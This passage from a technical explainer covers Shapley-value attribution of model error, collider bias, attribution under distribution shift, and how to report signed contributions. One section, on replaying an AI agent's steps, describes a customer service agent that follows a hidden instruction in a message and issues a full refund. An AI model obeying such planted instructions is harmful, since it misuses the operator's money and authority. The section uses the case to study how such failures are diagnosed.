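where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes and has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

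Martin and Haufe divide the best possible prediction of diabetes, using conditional removal, so their contributions concern predictions and not errors. From their formula we can work out the probability of diabetes for two patients who both have a glucose level of 130:

| Information available | Patient with carbohydrates of 100 | Patient with carbohydrates of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.150 | 0.150 |
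| carbohydrates only | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| glucose only | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| both | 0.000 | 0.994 |

For the first patient, carbohydrates change nothing if they are added first and lower the probability by 0.177 if they are added second, so their prediction contribution is about −0.09. For the second patient, their contribution is +0.41. Across patients, a large breakfast seems to protect against diabetes, although carbohydrates have no effect on diabetes in this example.

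A large breakfast already explains a high glucose level, which makes diabetes less likely. Glucose is a collider, meaning that carbohydrates and diabetes both influence it. Carbohydrates and diabetes are independent among all patients, but among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, an effect called collider bias. The association is real within such a group and useful for prediction, but it does not mean that eating more would lower anyone's risk.

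Marginal removal gives the same impression. The best model lowers its prediction when we raise the carbohydrate input and keep glucose fixed, so the claim about the model's inputs is true here, even though the claim about the world is false.

The misleading suggestion that breakfast is protective does not carry over to error contributions. Suppose the first patient does not have diabetes and the second does. With squared error, carbohydrates have an error contribution of about −0.02 for the first patient and −0.34 for the second. They lower the error in both cases because knowing about breakfast makes the glucose reading easier to interpret. However, these contributions cannot show that breakfast affects diabetes, since carbohydrates lower the error here without having any effect on the outcome.

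### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe propose changing how the other features enter the calculation. When they measure what feature j adds to a group S, they set the features in S by intervention instead of conditioning on their observed values:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\operatorname{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\operatorname{do}(S)]$$

They average these differences with the usual Shapley weights and call the result a cc-Shapley value, short for causal context.

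If the doctor in the example fixes the patient's glucose level with an infusion, the level gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of 0. To compute the value for glucose, we set carbohydrate intake instead. Nothing else in the example causes carbohydrate intake, so setting it gives the same probabilities as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary contribution of −0.06 for the first patient and +0.44 for the second.

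The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the first patient, that change is −0.15 and the values sum to −0.06. Martin and Haufe accept this to remove collider bias, but a similar calculation for the loss would therefore not fully divide the error.

A feature's cc-Shapley value is provably zero if no open path in the causal graph connects the feature to the target. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Tests on simulated data agree with the theory. In 3,000 random linear systems with eight features, the tests compared a feature's relationship with the target before and after taking a second feature into account. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the relationship, but intervening on it did not. In another simulation, body mass index raised the risk of diabetes.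 Its ordinary Shapley values suggested the opposite, while its cc-Shapley values had the right direction.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein from seven others in a published dataset. Ordinary Shapley values for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, as was PKC's association with the target when considered alone. Nobody knows the correct values for this dataset, and cc-Shapley tends to return that standalone association for any feature when the other features act only as colliders.

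The answer depends on the causal graph. For the random linear systems, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data because the noise was not normally distributed. In general, finding a valid graph takes expert knowledge, and Martin and Haufe also assume no hidden common causes. If someone drew arrows from carbohydrates and glucose to diabetes because the model uses them to predict it, fixing glucose would leave the apparent link between breakfast and diabetes intact. The large breakfast would again seem protective.

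Even with the correct graph, a cc-Shapley value does not measure a feature's effect on the outcome. Glucose gets a large value in the example because diabetes raises glucose, but lowering glucose would not remove the diabetes. Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley, which intervenes on the feature itself as well as on the others. Do-Shapley gives zero to both carbohydrates and glucose, which is correct if we want to know what causes diabetes.

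Another approach keeps the ordinary changes but uses only the orders in which causes join before their effects. This is meant to give an early cause credit for everything that follows from it. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, tested this idea on squared error, where a negative contribution means less error.

Interactions can give a later variable more credit than the root cause. In one example from Kelen and colleagues, X1 and E are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, X2 = X1 + 2E, and the target is (X1 + X2)². X1 is the root cause, so it is always added first. Adding X1 lowers the loss by 32, and adding X2 then lowers it by 96. X2 gets three times the credit, partly because its share includes the whole interaction between X1 and E. Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method is not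 always reliable for finding root causes, and they recommend using it with models that add up separate effects.

### A large share without a causal effect

Ma and Tourani show that Shapley values need not match causal structure, even when the game measures predictive performance and the model is the best possible one. In their example, A, B and C cause both the target and S, but S and the target do not affect each other. S still gets the largest share of R² because it summarizes all three causes in one number.

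In a second example, a variable C influences the target only through A and B. The game measures accuracy, so a positive value means the variable improves predictions. C gets 0.219, while A and B get 0.090 each, so the indirect cause gets more than the two direct causes combined. C has four possible values, and its value usually reveals both A and B. Neither A nor B helps much alone, because the target depends mainly on whether they match.

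The separate changes in the Shapley formula contain more causal information than their average. Ma and Tourani prove that, under certain conditions, every change is non-zero exactly when an arrow connects the feature directly to the target, so a single zero rules out the feature as a direct cause or direct effect of the target. The proof requires a performance measure that is highest only when the predicted probabilities are right. It also assumes that the data contain no accidental independence. The XOR example violates this assumption because both coin flips cause the target directly, but neither improves the prediction alone.

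Non-zero changes still do not show the direction of causation. Ma and Tourani's counterexamples also leave open how often large contributions mislead people about causes in practice.

### Dividing a performance drop among changes in the data

Some researchers change the players to find the cause of a failure. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model that performs well on one population, the source, and worse on another, the target. Its players are the mechanisms that generate the data. A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as a patient's vital signs given age.

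For each group of mechanisms, the method calculates the model's performance when only those mechanisms have changed, by giving more weight to source cases that resemble the new data. The Shapley values then divide the whole change in performance among the mechanisms.

We can check an example by hand with their formulas for a simple case. A model predicts Y = X, which is exactly right in the source population, where X has mean 0 and variance 1. In the target population, the mean of X is 2 and the relationship has changed to Y = 2X.

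| What has changed | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| distribution of X | 0 |
| relationship between X and Y | 1 |
| both | 5 |

The change in X adds 0 to the loss if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, +2. The change in the relationship adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its contribution is +3. The new values of X would not raise the loss by themselves, but they increase the loss from the changed relationship.

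A positive value means more error here because the performance measure is a loss. If the measure is accuracy, a change that harms the model gets a negative value. Swapping the two populations reverses every sign. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a similar division but subtracts performance after deployment from performance in training, so if higher scores are better, a positive value means the change harmed the model.

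The causal reading of a contribution depends mainly on the assumed graph. Zhang and colleagues compare two situations in which the means of X and Y both rise and the same model's error grows by the same amount. The whole contribution should go to Y if Y causes X, because the change began in Y, and to X if X causes Y. When they used the wrong graph in a simulation where only the relationship between X and Y had changed, the method attributed the change in error to two mechanisms. The contributions add up to the total change under either graph, so checking their sum does not show whether the graph is wrong.

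Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data include every variable in the graph, that mechanisms can change independently, and that the source population contains cases like those in the target population. If the new patients are unlike any earlier ones, reweighting the earlier patients' data cannot represent them.

In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues used intensive care records to train a model to predict deaths in the midwestern United States, then tested it on patients in the South. They deliberately left many older patients out of the training data to create a known difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. Adding more older patients to the training data and retraining the model reduced the performance drop by 36.6%.

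This follow-up is better causal evidence than the contribution alone, because the researchers acted on the suspected cause and the model improved. But they had planted the age difference, and they had no such check for the other mechanisms. The ages were correct and the model had seen too few older patients, so the result does not mean that the age feature was faulty.

In a second study, they trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from each of five hospitals and tested them on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to differences in the images and little to differences in the relationship between images and labels. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label the images by looking at them.

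*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a simpler method that needs neither a full graph nor Shapley values. It separates a drop in performance caused by a different mix of cases from one caused by a different relationship between features and outcomes, and compares that relationship only for kinds of cases that are common in both populations. In their example, an employment model's accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Such a split can suggest whether to collect new labels or reweight the old data, but it may not identify the underlying cause. Cai and colleagues note that a relationship can appear to change because an unrecorded factor has changed. *ShapShift* (2026) describes an intermediate method by Feng and colleagues, which uses Shapley values but only requires sorting the features into two groups.

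A mechanism can also be a piece of software. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) includes data processing in the causal graph, so a failed job that produces blank values counts as a changed mechanism. The broken link in the hospital study would also count, and a graph that included the records system could in principle separate it from a real change in anaesthesia.

### Faults that appear before the true outcomes

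These methods need labelled data from the new population. Decker and colleagues developed Explanatory Performance Estimation for use when the inputs have changed and the new outcomes are not yet known. It matches each new case with the earlier case it most resembles, using a technique that finds the smallest total change that would turn one dataset into the other. It then assumes that the new case has the same true answer as its match.

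The players are the features, as in the error game. A feature that has joined takes its new value, and the others keep their values from the matched case. The contributions therefore split the estimated change in loss from before the shift to after it among the features. This is similar to using the correct sensor reading as the reference point in the base example, except that the program has to estimate the correct reading.

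A causal interpretation is reasonable if the matched case shows what the new case would have looked like without the fault and the fault has not changed the true answer. Dust on a camera lens, for example, changes a photograph of a handwritten digit but not the digit. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the answers change by at most ε and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is wrong by at most 2ε.

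The assumption fails when the outcomes themselves change. In the hospital study, new catheters shortened some procedures, so a duration taken from an earlier patient with similar records would be too long. The method would miss the resulting rise in error.

Decker and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial faults such as fog, spots and changes in brightness to four sets of images. They then restored groups of pixels and checked whether the actual change in loss agreed with the contributions. Average correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, while those for two simpler methods were usually close to zero. On tables with missing values, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, and seven of the eight were 0.12 or lower. These results are fairly good evidence that the contributions reflect cause for visible faults in images, but weak evidence for tabular data.

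### Rerunning an agent's steps

When the failed system is a language-model agent, researchers can sometimes repeat part of the run and see whether it fails again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that does this. It keeps the steps before a chosen step, has the model redo that step and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the bad outcome occurs.

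In one of Shah's examples, a customer service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends the customer a courteous message. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah's rule is to choose the *latest* step at which redrawing it still clearly changes the outcome, after which the agent is committed to the failure.

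This rule picks one step, but two steps may be jointly responsible. For such cases, the software calculates Shapley values, with the steps as players. Steps in a coalition keep their actual actions, and the agent chooses again at the other steps. A coalition's value is the probability of a bad outcome, so a positive Shapley value means the action made failure more likely.

In Shah's test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The reported totals imply that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again:

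| Steps kept as they were | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.09 |
| either one | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

Each step raises the probability by 0.21 if it joins first and by 0.70 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.455. The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step got about 0.

These values are stronger evidence of cause than contributions computed from recorded data, because the software changes the steps and reruns the agent. But if a simulated tool behaves differently from the real one, or the software does not restore everything the agent had seen, the values describe a different situation from the original run. Shah's numerical tests use artificial systems with known answers, so they do not show how accurate the method is on real failures.

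This method can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes, because choosing again compares an action only with what the same model usually does. If both steps went wrong every time, all the probabilities in the table would be 1 and both Shapley values would be 0, even though the two mistakes together would cause every failure. To detect a consistent mistake, we have to force a different action, remove the hidden instruction or switch to another model, all of which Shah's software can do.

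## How should a signed contribution be reported so that readers understand it?

A report of an error contribution should state what the number compares, which direction means more error, and which questions readers are likely to ask but can't answer from it. In studies of Shapley charts, people mostly understand what a chart shows, but they also use it to answer questions it can't settle. Those studies all concern prediction contributions, and there appears to be no published user study of error contributions, so advice about them rests partly on inference.

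### How people read signed bars

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each saw a SHAP chart for an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit and had received a score of 31. They generally understood which features had affected the score most and in which direction. But four also thought the sign and size showed how the score would respond if a feature changed. One said that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

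Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people, 158 of whom saw SHAP charts. These participants answered ten questions about two new applicants. The chart contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers. We can work out the last column from the other two.

| Help before the test | All questions | Answerable from the chart | Not answerable from the chart |
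|---|---|---|---|
| A brief note | 49.3% | 67.6% | 37% |
| A chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 61.5% | 79.2% | 50% |
| A chatbot that also gave an explanation suited to the question | 76.0% | 80.4% | 73% |

Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of their advantage over the first group. The extra time can't explain the gap between the two chatbot groups, which took about the same time. Participants' accuracy also rose on the answerable questions, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often.

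Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested several kinds of chart on 818 people, most of them non-experts. People understood a loan model better when the chart explicitly showed the sign and size of each feature's effect. Some found SHAP's colours, red for positive and blue for negative, counterintuitive. Red may work better when the values explain error, since a positive contribution then means more error, but this is untested.

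When participants were asked what had helped them understand the model, 16 named the base value, where a SHAP chart starts, as most useful and 52 named it as least useful. The sign of an error contribution depends on the starting loss, so stating that loss in the sentence that reports the contribution is safer than leaving it on an axis.

Written text may help too. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), users found SHAP charts easier to understand when text accompanied them, and laypeople benefited most from text tailored to the context. These findings come from users' ratings rather than tests of understanding. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, some experts found SHAP charts confusing, and one said they usually understood written text better than plots.

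### More confidence without more accuracy

People's ratings of how well they understand a model can be misleading. Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between these ratings and how well people actually understood the model.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what replaces an absent feature. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on subjects ranging from payment fraud to maternal health. They saw the model's risk score and, except in some cases included for comparison, an explanation made up of a chart of the four largest contributions and short sentences based on them. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether any explanation shown was clear or confusing.

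No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and these estimates are uncertain enough that a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The odds of higher confidence were between 1.02 and 1.58 times the odds without an explanation, and conditional removal had the largest effect. The version that replaced absent features with zeros was rated the least clear.

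The study shows that a report can make readers more confident without making their decisions measurably better, although it did not test whether participants understood the sign or size of a contribution. To test a report on error contributions, we should therefore ask readers what would happen if a feature were missing, not whether they found the report clear.

### What an explanation card contains

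Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever supplies an explanation should add a card setting out what readers can and cannot conclude from it. They imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. From this value, or from a plot of SHAP values against age for many patients, the doctor might wrongly assume:

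- stability: similar patients have similar SHAP values for age;
- extrapolation: this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because the SHAP value for age is zero for a 53-year-old patient;
- monotonicity: the predicted risk rises with age, because the SHAP values do.

In one of Günther and colleagues' examples from real heart disease data, the SHAP values for age seem to rise with age among similar patients, but raising one patient's age in the model lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because the other features' SHAP values also change. The researchers also mention the common mistake of assuming that SHAP values reveal real-world relationships, although their imagined doctor only wants to know whether to trust the prediction. They anticipated these mistakes and did not observe them in doctors, but four of the nine interviewees did something close to extrapolation.

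Their card for the doctor contains the model's score, what a positive score means, the patient's SHAP values and a description of a group of 50 similar patients. For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values in this group with a trend line. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when only that feature varies. If these lines are far apart, the trend is a poor guide to what would happen if the feature changed. A short text explains how to read the plot.

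The same assumptions are even less safe for error contributions. Stability can fail completely, because the sign also depends on the true value. Extrapolation and monotonicity hold for predictions when a model adds up its features' effects, but they can fail for errors even then. In the base example, if feature 1 rises from 2 to 3 while feature 2 stays at 3 and the true value stays at 5, feature 1's error contribution goes from −10 to −12. The feature seems more helpful, but the model's loss rises from 0 to 1. A card for error contributions should therefore also plot the loss as the feature varies.

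Günther and colleagues acknowledge that cards for SHAP become technical, and they leave testing them on users to future work.

### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item reporting checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Seven items affect how we read the sign and size:

- the output that the method divides, which can be a loss;
- what counts as a feature, and whether the numbers are signed, absolute or rescaled;
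- the reference point;
- the removal rule;
- the sampling method;
- the approximation error;
- known problems, such as correlated features.

The other three cover the method's mathematical properties and tests of its reliability.

Their one-paragraph sample report on a credit model includes the output (the probability of default), the 14 features, the 1,000 reference cases and the removal method (marginal). It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

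Because they wrote the checklist for contributions in general, it leaves out some of what a reader needs to interpret an error contribution:

| What to state | Why it matters | In the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss and its unit | another loss can change the ranking or the sign | yes |
| Whether positive means more or less error | methods use opposite conventions | no |
| The reference point and its loss | another reference can reverse the sign | the reference, but not its loss |
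| The removal rule, and whether predictions or losses are averaged | both can change a contribution | the removal rule only |
| The model, the cases and their true values | the same prediction can be helpful or harmful | the model and inputs, but not the true values |
| Whether the values are local or global | a feature that helps on average can do harm in one case | yes |
| The uncertainty | a value near zero may be sampling error | approximation error only |

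For a global contribution, the uncertainty should also cover the choice of test cases.

### A complete report of the base example

With these items, a report on the base example could read:

> The model adds its two features. For the case (4, 3), it predicted 7 and the true value was 5, so the squared error was 4. Setting both features to 0 gives a squared error of 25. Relative to that baseline, feature 1 lowered the error by 12 and feature 2 lowered it by 9. These are local Shapley values of the squared error, −12 and −9, where negative means less error. We replaced absent features with 0. The values are exact because we calculated the error for all four combinations of features, but they describe only this case. They do not give the effect of removing one feature. Without feature 1 the squared error would still be 4, and without feature 2 it would be 1.

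The first paragraph is enough for someone who only wants the result. The last two sentences are for anyone thinking of dropping a feature.

A global report needs the number of cases and how often the sign varies. For the three cases with inputs (4, 3) and true values of 5, 5 and 2, it could read, "Feature 1 lowered the average squared error by 4. It lowered the error in two cases and raised it in the third. We cannot tell from three cases how the feature would affect others." With a larger dataset, we would add a confidence interval and say which sources of uncertainty it covers.

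### Three sentences to avoid

The three faulty sentences below show mistakes that are easy to make when summarizing a correct calculation. The calculations all use the base model with inputs (4, 3) and reference (0, 0), but their true values differ.

| Result | Faulty sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| True value 2; x1 has a contribution of +12 | "x1 causes errors." | "In this case, x1 raised the squared error by 12 on average over the two orders of joining, compared with setting both features to 0." |
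| True value 3.5; x2 has a contribution of 0 | "x2 is unimportant." | "x2's effects cancel in this case. It lowers the squared error by 12 if it joins first and raises it by 12 if it joins second." |
| True value 2; x1 has a contribution of +12 | "Removing x1 would cut the error by this amount." | "Setting x1 to 0 and keeping x2 would cut the squared error in this case from 25 to 1. We have not tested a retrained model." |

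The first faulty sentence generalizes a result about one case and suggests that something is wrong with x1. The third gives the wrong amount, since the error would fall by 24, not 12.

Sarpong and Commey list similar mistakes that they say appear in published applied papers. One is the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's contribution. The four interviewees assumed something close to this.

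### Do so many qualifications defeat the purpose?

People use explanations to save effort, and a number that needs a page of conditions may not save them any. There is some evidence for this objection, as experts in the *ContextualSHAP* study preferred short explanations. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit at the start would burden readers, who would have to work out which ones matter to them, but Günther and colleagues want the supplier to state the limits from the start. Neither group tested a long list of warnings against a short one, so we do not know which approach works better.

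However, the brief note that Xuan and colleagues tested was not enough. People who saw only the note recognized an unanswerable question 37% of the time. A short explanation also doesn't save readers effort if it leads them to the wrong decision.

The objection is stronger when a report gives every qualification the same prominence. The comparison, the direction and the case belong in the main sentence, because the number has no clear meaning without them. The removal rule and the details of the calculation can come later. A warning is most useful when it addresses a decision the reader may be about to make.

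A report of a signed contribution should also answer the reader's question. In the online study, explaining the chart's limits raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 37% to 50%, and adding a suitable explanation raised it to 73%. Extra charts alone may not be enough, because some of the nine interviewees, who saw three kinds of explanation side by side, used the new charts to confirm their earlier misreadings. If the reader is deciding whether to drop a feature, the report should therefore explain that the Shapley value does not show whether to drop it, and then give the loss without the feature. If that is all the reader needs, the report can leave out the Shapley value.
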